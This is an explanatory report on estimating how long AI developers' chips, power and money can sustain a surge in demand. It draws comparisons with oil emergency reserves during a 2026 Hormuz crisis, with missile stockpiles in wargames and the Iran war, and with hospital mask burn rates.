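# Estimating how long AI developers' compute and energy supplies can sustain a surge

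## What a surge is and what it can use up

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that need uninterrupted electricity. A surge is a period in which a developer needs more computing than its normal supply provides, because demand has jumped, supply has fallen, or both. Endurance is how long the developer can maintain a stated level of service. Someone planning for a surge would want to know, for example, how long the developer could carry on if demand doubled tomorrow or if no new chips arrived.

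A developer whose chips are all busy cannot meet doubled demand for even an hour, but if demand stayed flat, it could go years without new chips because the ones it has would keep working. Governments, armies and hospitals have methods for estimating how long their supplies of oil, ammunition and masks will last. Those methods assume that supplies are used up as people draw on them, whereas chips can be used again.

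### Three kinds of surge

The most familiar surge is a jump in customer use. In 2025, demand for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, grew faster than the company could find computing power for it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Anthropic limited free use and raised some prices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the amount of computing it would need as a "cone of uncertainty", so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. Annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

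Even without a surprise hit, use grows quickly. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli news report from October 2026, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier. (Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.) Developers expect this growth and order chips for it. Growth becomes a surge when demand rises faster than the capacity on order.

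A research sprint is a surge that the developer creates, so it can choose when to begin and pause if it must. Training is the computing that produces a model. A large training run can last weeks or months, and no run is certain to succeed, as Anthropic told investors in a passage that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes. A failed run may have to start again, which lengthens the sprint. Training also often competes for chips with inference, which is running the finished model for users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who said that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest.

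The last kind is a loss of supply, which can happen without any change in demand. A halt in deliveries of new chips hurts a developer only as fast as its needs grow or its old chips wear out, while losing capacity already in use hurts immediately. Anthropic's list of causes, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, includes natural disasters, tension with China, power grid failures and trade restrictions. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so a single event in Taiwan could stop most deliveries.

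A developer's fleet (all the chips it can use, owned or rented) could also shrink without any chips failing, if the owners of rented chips keep more capacity for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use, according to *AI Chip Owners* by the research group Epoch AI. Their suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also sell their own AI models. Anthropic has told investors that these companies could favour their own products when they allocate capacity.

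### What counts as carrying on

An estimate of endurance means little until the planner has set the level of service to maintain. According to CNAS, a developer short of computing can tighten customers' usage limits, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a lower-quality product. Each of these lets the same fleet sustain a surge for longer. Endurance ends on the first day of rationing if the standard is that no customer notices anything, but it may last far longer if only hospitals and large businesses must get answers.

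Developers have already taken steps at different points on this scale. In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers use up their five-hour allowances faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Weekly allowances stayed the same, so the change pushed work into quieter hours without reducing the total a subscriber could do. OpenAI went further and scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free computing for its core services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026).

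Outsiders should not assume that every new limit reflects a shortage, though. In November 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model began reaching their limits 40% faster, so the same plan allowed about 29% less work. Some users suspected a lack of chips. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, OpenAI said it had been undercharging by mistake and had corrected the error.

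### Stocks, flows and lost hours

A stock is an amount held at one moment, such as the oil in a tank. A flow is an amount delivered or used per unit of time, such as barrels per day. The burn rate is the amount used from the stock per unit of time. Dividing the stock by the burn rate gives a first estimate of how long oil will last. A country with 90 million barrels that burns 1 million a day can last 90 days. If 0.4 million barrels a day still arrive, the stock falls by only 0.6 million a day and lasts 150 days. This calculation works because a barrel left in the tank today is still there next month.

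A developer's fleet is a stock of chips, but the developer uses a flow of chip-hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour. The market also sells computing by the hour. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy, a publisher of commodity prices, began daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips in dollars per GPU-hour (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip). Unused hours can't be stored. If a chip stands idle on Sunday night, its owner has no extra hour to use on Monday morning, which makes it hard to model a national compute reserve on oil reserves. A developer can, however, store the results of computing. If it finishes a training run early, it has the model and free chips afterwards, so it can shift some work in time.

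A fleet therefore does not empty like a tank. It falls short in four other ways.

Demand can outgrow it. Suppose a developer could serve 25% more than it serves today, and its computing needs began to grow fourfold a year, as Google's token count did. The spare capacity would be gone in about two months, with every chip still in place. (Computing does not rise exactly in step with tokens, since some models need much more work per token than others.)

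Chips can fail or go out of service, but this usually happens slowly, and operators have some control over it. Meta, for example, has said it will run some older data centres past their planned lifetime because it cannot get new servers fast enough.

Of the four, power can stop the most quickly. A planner also has to count more electricity than the chips alone need. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips once the servers, networks and building are included.

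Money is a stock that can run out. According to thezvi's reading of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, in the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It has committed $895.4 billion through 2045, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, under contracts that it largely cannot leave. If the payments were spread evenly, they would come to about $47 billion a year, and the cash would cover less than three years of them with no revenue. This is a simplification, since the real payments will be concentrated in some years.

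Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate of loss, its cash would last for decades. The danger is that revenue falls while the bills stay fixed, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time. Richer companies are also spending heavily. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Still, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, examined Anthropic's expansion and judged that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for a surge of weeks or months, and the other three limits matter more.

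### A common unit for chips

Fleets mix chips of many makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after Nvidia's 2023 H100 chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. (8-bit operations use low-precision numbers, which are enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speed.

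A fleet of 100,000 H100e can yield at most 2.4 million H100e-hours a day. Real output is lower because no chip runs at peak speed all the time. H100e also does not account for memory. In inference, a chip's memory bandwidth often matters as much as its arithmetic speed, so two fleets with the same H100e may serve quite different numbers of users. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so its figures do not directly give the fleet size of a developer that rents chips.

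### From chip factory to powered data centre

New computing capacity depends on a long supply chain. Nvidia, Google and others design the chips, and TSMC makes the computing parts on silicon discs called wafers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory attached to most AI chips. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Advanced packaging then joins the computing parts and the memory on one base. Other companies build the chips into servers, and data-centre operators install and connect the servers, which can't run until the site has power.

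The early steps take the longest. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, while installing delivered chips takes weeks or months. Nvidia's largest cloud customers recently got its new Vera Rubin systems working in about one month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A developer unprepared for a surge can therefore speed up the last steps but not the first. The delay also gives some protection, because chips that have already left a factory keep reaching data centres for a while after the factory stops. A power failure at a data centre, however, takes effect immediately.

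### The shortage of 2026

All this matters more because developers do not have plenty of spare chips in 2026. CNAS found in May that chip production had become the tightest limit on growth, whereas in 2024 and 2025 the tightest limit had most often been power. TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometre chips, the type in the newest AI processors, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. TSMC and the big memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, because earlier booms had left them with more factory capacity than they could use.

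Supply has grown a great deal since then but has not caught up with demand. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% in a year. Yet that same month Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Some capacity Microsoft expected from other companies had also arrived late.

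Rental prices are probably the best evidence of demand because they show what an hour on a chip costs today, whereas orders can mislead. After the pandemic, chip buyers placed double orders to be sure of getting something, and manufacturers who believed the orders built too much. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same few customers, though supply still lags behind demand for now, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Between January and October, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for its newer B200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The same figures show that rents for the six-year-old A100 also rose, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

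Such prices make it expensive to keep chips idle in case of a surge. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a price of $9.52 an hour for a B200 in late November. At that rate, keeping 10,000 chips idle would mean forgoing about $830 million a year. Developers are also wary of overbuying. Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against it, and Axios reported that he would rather lose some customers for a time than pay for capacity that might go unused.

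By autumn, power and labour were short as well as chips. Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing, described a huge shortage of both in September. One of the company's builders in upstate New York was competing with a football stadium for electricians. That month, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both developers were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects ran late. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, so a 30-megawatt site would add less than 1%.

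## Oil reserves: days of cover and the speed of release

Since the 1970s, governments have estimated how long their oil would last, and in 2026 a war led them to use those estimates. After Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in 1973, a group of oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which now has 32 members. Each member that imports more oil than it exports must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. The IEA expresses these stocks as days of cover, which is a stock divided by its daily use or, in this case, by daily net imports.

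### The 90-day rule

The formula is short:

days of cover = emergency reserves ÷ daily net imports

The IEA averages daily net imports over the previous calendar year. It counts crude oil and refined fuels such as petrol and diesel, but not fuel for international shipping or naphtha, a light oil product used mainly to make plastics. It subtracts 4% from crude imports to account for the naphtha that refineries make from crude, and multiplies refined fuel imports by 1.065 to convert them into the crude needed to make them. Oil that a country buys to fill its reserve does not count as an import, so building up stocks does not raise the target.

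The reserves go through the same conversions, or a country may instead count only its main fuels and multiply them by 1.25. The agency then deducts 10% for unrecoverable oil, such as the "tank bottoms" that pumps do not reach. Commercial stocks count as well as government ones, and some of the oil may be in another country. A company can also meet its obligation with "tickets", contracts that give it the right to buy someone else's oil in a crisis. The seller of a ticket cannot count that oil towards its own obligation.

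Suppose a country imports 800,000 barrels of crude and 200,000 barrels of refined fuel a day, and has 70 million barrels of crude and 30 million of fuel in storage. Dividing reserves by daily imports gives 100 days of cover. Under the IEA's method, daily net imports come to 981,000 barrels and reserves to 89.2 million, which gives 91 days, just above the required 90.

Those 91 days assume that all imports stop and that people go on using oil as before, so they are not a forecast of when the country would run out. A country that produces half of its own oil could hold 90 days of net imports but only 45 days of consumption. European Union law therefore requires 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater, according to Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks statistics*. In the Netherlands, for example, net imports give a misleading picture of oil use because the chemical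 industry uses so much naphtha, according to *Stockholding obligation* by COVA, the Dutch stockholding agency.

The United States holds the largest emergency reserve of any member but has no 90-day obligation because it is a net exporter. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) points out that a shortage abroad still raises US prices.

### How many days 400 million barrels last

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. About 20 million barrels a day passed through it in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. (The closure also cut off about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, so one war can cause several shortages at once.) On 11 March, the IEA (2026) announced that its members would release 400 million barrels, the largest of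 the six joint releases in its history. Members held over 1.2 billion barrels in public reserves, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation.

Commentators immediately converted the 400 million barrels into days, with very different results. RANE's *IEA announces record high release from strategic oil reserves* (2026) put the release at less than four days of world supply. Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026) put it at 26 days of the crude that normally passes through the strait. According to González's *International Energy Agency calls for release of strategic oil reserves* (2026), officials said the oil would offset 124 days of shortages. The day after the announcement, the IEA forecast that the war would cut world supply by 8 million barrels a day, a loss the release would cover for 50 days.

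| Divisor | Million barrels a day | Days that 400 million barrels last |
|---|---|---|
| World consumption in 2026 | 102.3 | 4 |
| All oil through the strait in 2025 | 20 | 20 |
| Crude oil through the strait (implied by Enerdata) | 15.4 | 26 |
| Forecast fall in world supply | 8 | 50 |
| Shortage implied by the officials' figure | 3.2 | 124 |

World consumption is the least useful of these divisors, since nobody expected the world's entire oil supply to stop. The officials' figure implies a much smaller shortage than other estimates do. It may instead have described the pace of delivery, because 400 million barrels spread over four months is about 3.3 million a day.

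A reserve has to fill the gap that remains after producers have found other routes. In April, EPRINC (2026), an American energy research group, took the 14.2 million barrels of crude a day that had gone through the strait and subtracted the 5 million carried by a Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea and the 0.3 million carried by an Iraqi pipeline. That left a gap of 8.9 million barrels a day, or 45 days of cover. But those pipelines already carried some oil before the war, and only the increase since then reduces the gap. API's *Alternative routes have helped keep some Middle East crude oil exports moving* (2026), from the American oil industry's trade body, implies a gap of about 12 million barrels a day with the strait fully shut, or 33 days of cover. Both figures exclude the 5.9 million barrels a day of refined products, which had no other way out.

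### How fast the oil can come out

All these figures assume that oil reaches users as fast as they need it. The drawdown rate is the fastest rate at which a stored supply can reach users. If the shortfall exceeds this rate, users go short from the first day, however much oil is in store.

The United States promised 172 million of the 400 million barrels and planned to deliver them in about 120 days, or 1.4 million barrels a day. The oil lies in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana, and operators pump water in underneath to push it up. The planned rate is well within the reserve's design rate, which GAO gives as 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, starting within 13 days of an order.

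The reserve has never run at anything close to that rate. In the previous large release, in 2022, its best week averaged 1.2 million barrels a day, according to Argus Media's *US to release 172mn bl from SPR* (2026). The new plan called for a faster pace than that for four months. Crews had to make repeated emergency repairs to leaking pumps and pipes during the 2022 release, even though it averaged only about 1 million barrels a day. A $1.4 billion project to restore the full design rate was due to finish by 2024. The Energy Department now expects to complete a reduced version, which omits one of the four sites, in 2028.

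The release began slowly, with only 378,000 barrels out of the caverns by 27 March, according to weekly figures collected by Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), a specialist blog. The pace then picked up, and Revell (2026), in *Oil in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve falls to lowest level since 1983*, reported a fall of 6.1 million barrels in one summer week, or about 0.9 million a day. On the original schedule, the last barrel would have left in July. In late November, releases were still about 27 million barrels short of the promised total and had averaged about 0.6 million a day since the end of March, less than half the planned rate. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since the department awards the oil to buyers in batches and did not award the last 40 million barrels until autumn.

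The joint release followed a similar course. Members had delivered about 290 million barrels by 22 July, according to *Substantial emergency crude stocks held in reserve* (Mazumder, 2026). That is an average of 2.2 million a day since the announcement. By mid-October the total had reached only about 330 million, so deliveries in the 12 weeks after 22 July averaged less than 0.5 million a day.

Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports, citing IEA data, that world oil output from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. Up to July, the release made up for roughly a quarter of that loss. In March, Felipe Elink Schuurman, who runs the market data company Sparta Commodities, estimated that emergency and commercial stocks together could supply 4 to 6 million barrels a day at best, against a crude deficit of 5 to 8 million,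 and said this "does not close the gap" (Reuters, *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says*, 2026).

The IEA's figures show roughly what closed the gap. Oil use in the second and third quarters was 4.4 million barrels a day lower than a year before, largely because prices were high and Gulf products were unavailable. The world's emergency and commercial oil stocks fell by a combined 509 million barrels between the start of the war and the end of September, or 2.4 million a day. In 2025 the world had also produced about 1.3 million barrels a day more than it used, so it could lose that much without going short. Together these come to about 8 million barrels a day. Lower use contributed almost twice as much as all the stocks, so an estimate that assumed a fixed burn rate would have missed the largest part of the adjustment.

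### From a crude shortage to a diesel shortage

At one stage, the war cut oil flows through the Strait of Hormuz from about 20 million barrels a day to 2.7 million (OGN, *Strait of Hormuz crisis reshapes global oil markets*, 2026). Renewed fighting in the summer disrupted exports again, but by September the flow had recovered to 10.9 million barrels a day (Schuler, *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*, 2026). In October, the world produced more oil than it used for the first time since the war began.

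Stocks rose by 52 million barrels that month because the oil aboard ships increased by 86 million barrels. Stocks on land kept falling, to their lowest level since at least 2016. According to Libnanews' *Oil* (2026), refineries cannot use a cargo until it has arrived and been unloaded. A stock figure that includes oil at sea therefore overstates what is immediately available.

By then the worst shortage was of diesel. The Middle East exported 1.9 million barrels a day of refined products in September, compared with 4.7 million before the war, and attacks on Russian energy sites reduced supplies further. The emergency release was poorly matched to the diesel shortage because most of it was crude. In the breakdown of pledges that the IEA (2026) published in March, crude made up 301 million of the 426 million barrels, including everything from the United States. The pledges also counted 28 million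 barrels of extra production, nearly all of it from Canada, alongside the oil released from stocks.

On 2 October, the G7 group of large economies responded by agreeing to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel over four months. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan concluded that these were mostly barrels already promised in March, so adding the two announcements together would count most of the same oil twice, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026) reports that, as of November, 71 million barrels of the March pledge were still due by the end of February 2027, only 15 million of them diesel.

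IEA governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels in October, including more than 200 million of diesel. The American reserve is in a weaker position, having fallen from 415 million barrels before the release to 270 million in late November. Analysts expect it to fall to about 240 million. Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* describes a debate over how much further it can fall without damage to the caverns. Many analysts suspect that it is at or near the minimum it needs to operate. If they are right, much more than 10% of the oil is unusable. Andy Lipow, an oil consultant, says oil can't be released as fast when the reserve is nearly empty, so the remaining oil would probably come out more slowly.

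GAO says the reserve was built to release oil about six times faster than it can take it in. At that ratio, replacing 172 million barrels would take about eight months, even if every pump worked as designed.

### Prices and the time bought

The release did not bring prices down for long. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, reached $119.50 a barrel on 9 March and was near $90 two days later, when the IEA announced its decision. By 16 March it was above $102. That day Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said the release had calmed the market and that prices were well below those of a week earlier. Reuters noted that they were about $10 higher than on the day of the announcement. Benchmark crude reached a record $144 in early April. On 13 November, with Gulf exports recovering, Brent was at $96, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026).

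None of this shows what prices would have been without the release. War news was also moving prices, and traders may have reacted to talk of a release before the vote. Earlier releases do not settle the question either. Prices fell by more than 20% on the first day of the American attack on Iraq in 1991, when IEA members also released oil, but rose by 20% in 2022, when some investors took the release as a sign that the crisis was worse than they had thought.

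The IEA called the oil a "significant and welcome buffer" in March and later described the release as a short-term measure until ships could use the strait again. Analysts at the bank Macquarie were blunter about its size, writing "If that doesn't sound like much, it isn't" in a note that Al Jazeera's *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves* quotes. The doubts about pace proved correct, since deliveries never came close to replacing the lost supply. But IEA members still had oil to release when Gulf exports recovered, so the claim that the reserves bought time also seems fair. The release left the United States with a much smaller reserve for the next crisis.

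### Divisors and delivery rates for chips

A developer that keeps spare chips also needs to ask what to divide them by to calculate cover, and how fast they can enter service. Suppose its fleet of 500,000 H100e is fully busy, its needs grow by 10,000 H100e a month, and it has another 50,000 H100e in boxes. Dividing the spare chips by the monthly growth in need gives five months of cover. Dividing them by the size of the fleet gives a tenth, which is not a length of time.

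That holds only if the developer can install 10,000 H100e a month. If it has the electricians and power connections for only 4,000, it falls 6,000 short in the first month. After five months it is 30,000 H100e short, even though it still has 30,000 in boxes.

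## Munitions, medical supplies and minerals: estimating from use

An oil planner can start from last year's imports because a country's oil use changes little from year to year. For some other supplies, normal use is a poor guide to use in a crisis. An army at peace fires almost no missiles. In March 2020, one American hospital administrator told federal inspectors that the hospital had gone from using about 200 masks a day to 2,000. For supplies like these, the planner has to estimate the burn rate in a crisis before dividing the stock by it.

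Planners can measure use once a crisis has started, or imagine the crisis beforehand and calculate what people would use. Armies do both, while hospitals mostly measure. Officials who stockpile minerals for a war have to estimate use beforehand from an imagined war.

### Missiles in a wargame

In 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. CSIS (2023) based the game on historical data and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations. Two or three people played each side, according to slides published by the House Select Committee on China. They moved air and naval forces on a five-by-six-foot map of the western Pacific and fought the ground war on a smaller map of Taiwan. CSIS ran the game 24 times and kept it unclassified. A retired general who took part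 called the lack of classification the game's most significant feature, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

*Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (CSIS, 2023) used these games to argue that the United States would run out of some long-range missiles in less than a week. According to *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict* (Jones, 2023), the American side typically fired 4,000 JASSMs (cruise missiles that aircraft launch at land targets), 450 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs), 400 Harpoons and 400 Tomahawks in three weeks of fighting. That is about 250 long-range missiles a day.

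The LRASMs ran out within the first week in every game. They mattered most because they can hit ships from beyond the reach of Chinese air defences. Each takes nearly two years to make, and the US budget for 2023 proposed buying 88, so replacing 450 at that rate would take about five years.

Since the LRASMs always ran out, the figure of 450 probably reflects how many the players had, not how many they would have fired. The figures for other weapons may be distorted too, because players changed tactics as their long-range missiles ran low. A planner deciding how many missiles to buy needs to know the total demand, including unmet demand.

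### A year of war in a computer model

In January 2026, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published TIDALWAVE, a model that does estimate unmet demand. It simulates a war between the United States and China over 365 days, with major combat beginning on day 30. According to Greenway and Gustafson (2026), the model tracks fuel and munitions for each side. For each day, it compares what ships and aircraft need with what can reach them from stocks and new production, allowing for enemy attacks on the way. It then reports the day forces first run short, where they do and by how much.

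Heritage ran four scenarios, combining high or low American pressure with high or low Chinese pressure. With high American and low Chinese pressure, US forces needed 880 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) in five days of major operations, or 176 a day, according to Greenway, Gustafson and Fein (2026), in *Conclusions and Recommendations*. The actual stock is below 250, according to Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* (2026), and would last less than a day and a half at that rate.

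In the most intense scenarios, the United States loses ships and aircraft so quickly that some of its missiles go unused. Its fuel also lasts longer because fewer ships are left to burn it. A stock can therefore last a long time because the forces that use it have been destroyed. Where more of the fleet survives, munitions keep running down and fuel becomes the main limit on how long it can fight.

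These results assume that the war stays non-nuclear and that forces do not grow beyond their present size. The model also largely leaves out attacks on the American mainland, and American forces never attack China's oil reserve. Greenway and Gustafson say this last assumption keeps Chinese fuel flowing in several scenarios, so the continued supply is not a forecast. Because there was little public information on Chinese reserves, the analysts used ranges and stated assumptions.

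The model's most serious limit is that the pace of operations follows a script. Unlike the players in the CSIS game, its simulated commanders do not slow down or switch weapons when a missile becomes scarce. Greenway and Gustafson accept this and present the model mainly as a way to find weak points. The war with Iran, which began less than six weeks after they published it, showed how much real commanders change their pace.

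### Counting missiles in the Iran war

The Payne Institute, a research centre at the Colorado School of Mines, kept a running count of the munitions fired in the war, using public reports and expert checks. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), the United States, Israel and their allies used about 5,197 munitions of 35 types in four days. The analysts compared each type's use with its prewar stock to estimate how long the stock would last at that pace. They judged 21 types to be in good supply and the other 14 to be at risk of running short, including long-range missiles and the interceptors that shoot down incoming ones.

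The analysts calculated that, at the opening pace, Israel would run out of Arrow interceptors by about 12 March and the Gulf states would run out of THAAD interceptors by about 16 March. Both dates seem too late. Dividing the prewar stock by daily use gives the time from the first shot, but the analysts counted from the end of the fourth day. Israel had already used over half its Arrows by then, so at the same pace it would have run out by 8 March.

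Israel still had Arrow interceptors after 16 days because the pace of firing had dropped. FPRI had warned that the first four days were a peak. According to CSIS's April analysis, *Last Rounds?*, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in those days, and within a week its drone launches had fallen by 83% and its missile launches by 90%. *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, used the Payne Institute's later count of 11,294 munitions. The coalition's rate of fire had therefore fallen from about 1,300 munitions a day in the first four days to about 510 a day in the next twelve.

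TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report* cites a CSIS estimate that the US had about 3,100 Tomahawks, cruise missiles that ships and submarines fire at targets on land, before the war. Dividing that stock by the average daily use up to four different dates gives very different estimates of how long it would last.

| Period from the start of the war | Tomahawks fired | Average a day | Days that 3,100 would last |
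|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 375 | 94 | 33 |
| 16 days | over 500 | 31 | 99 |
| About a month | over 850 | 28 | 109 |
| 39 days, to the ceasefire | over 1,000 | 26 | 121 |

The counts come from different sources, and the last three are minimums, so the true durations are somewhat shorter. Even so, at the opening rate the United States would have used every Tomahawk in about a month, but it fought for 39 days and used about a third of them.

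This is partly because it found a substitute. Once American forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs, which cost less than $100,000 each and deliver the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM.

Simple projections came closer for Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which have no good substitute against ballistic missiles. After 16 days, the United States had fired nearly 40% of its own THAAD interceptors, according to Payne Institute estimates in Small Wars Journal's *Magazine depth* (2026). At that pace, it would have fired the last one around day 40. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the United States used 190 to 290 of about 360 THAAD interceptors in the 39 days, or 53% to 81%.

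### Which stock to divide

That range is wide partly because the Pentagon keeps its missile stocks and use secret. CSIS estimates a stock by using public budget documents to add up the missiles delivered over the past 20 years, their assumed shelf life. It deducts 5% for training and testing, then subtracts missiles fired in earlier campaigns or given to Ukraine. It estimates use from official statements, data from Gulf countries, the forces present and how those forces have fought before.

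Such estimates can change a good deal. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* gives CSIS's prewar THAAD figure as 452, about a quarter more than 360. Firing 190 to 290 would use 42% to 64% of that stock. The same article cites a CNN report that the military had used nearly 80%. An outsider cannot resolve this disagreement, and an error in the stock changes the estimate of endurance as much as an error in the burn rate does.

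A worldwide stock may also be the wrong one to use. CSIS thought the roughly 1,000 Tomahawks fired might have been nearly all of those in the region. Ships can't yet reload them at sea, so they have to return to port. The supply available to commanders in the Gulf may have lasted about 39 days, although two-thirds of the national stock was still elsewhere.

New production made little difference. Gulf News cites analysts who put Tomahawk deliveries at roughly 15 a month, or one every two days, while the navy was firing 26 a day. Counting these deliveries extends the 121 days in the table by only about two. CSIS found that a new order now takes about four years to arrive in full. Metrotoday's *Missili Usa, scorte sotto pressione* reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects rebuilding stocks of some interceptors to take at least five years, even with higher production.

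The better forecasts allowed for changes in the rate of use. Early in the war, Park, in *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, combined use so far with the use expected later and concluded that no American stock would fall to zero. That seems to have been correct, although one army official reportedly said that the new Precision Strike Missile had run out, which others denied. In November, after more fighting, CSIS judged that American munitions were enough to renew the war with Iran, but it had "great concern" about a war with China, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

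Commanders had also begun to ration Patriots and THAADs, and for much of August they did not answer Iranian attacks on oil tankers with high-end missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park warned that forces might have to take more risks over which attacks to intercept. Holding fire makes the stock last longer but weakens protection, a trade-off similar to one hospitals had made six years earlier.

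### Masks and gowns in a hospital

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave hospitals a spreadsheet called the Personal Protective Equipment Burn Rate Calculator. It covers items such as gowns, gloves, face shields, surgical masks and respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air). Staff enter the number of full boxes of each item and the number of patients, and the spreadsheet calculates average use and how long the remaining boxes will last.

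Suppose a hospital counts its boxes of respirators each morning:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full boxes in the morning | 100 | 92 | 82 | 70 |
| Patients | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Boxes used during the day | 8 | 10 | 12 | not yet known |

Subtracting each morning's count from the previous morning's gives the number of boxes used. Staff have to allow for any deliveries, or the hospital will seem to have used less than it did. Average use over the three days is 10 boxes a day. At that rate, the 70 boxes left on Thursday would last seven days.

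The estimate of seven days is too optimistic because it is based on average past use, and the number of patients is rising. The hospital has used 0.2 boxes per patient every day. With 70 patients on Thursday, it needs 14 boxes a day, so the stock would last five days if the number of patients stayed the same. If the number rises by 10 each day, the hospital will need 14, 16, 18 and 20 boxes from Thursday to Sunday, 68 in all, and will have two left on Monday morning.

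Use per patient is therefore a better basis than use per day, provided someone can forecast the number of patients. It also stays useful if the hospital opens another ward or sends patients elsewhere. But it stops holding when staff change how they use equipment, as they did in 2020.

Before the pandemic, staff normally threw a respirator away after seeing one patient. As supplies ran short, CDC guidance allowed them to keep the same one on for several patients, and then to take it off and wear it again, generally up to five times. One method was to give each worker five respirators to wear on different days and store in paper bags in between. In March 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also authorised a system for cleaning respirators with hydrogen peroxide vapour.

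If the hospital in the example starts using each respirator five times instead of once, its 70 patients will need 2.8 boxes a day instead of 14, and the same 70 boxes will last 25 days instead of five. Real savings would be smaller, since staff must discard respirators that become dirty or stop fitting. The burn rate falls only because the hospital has lowered its standard of protection.

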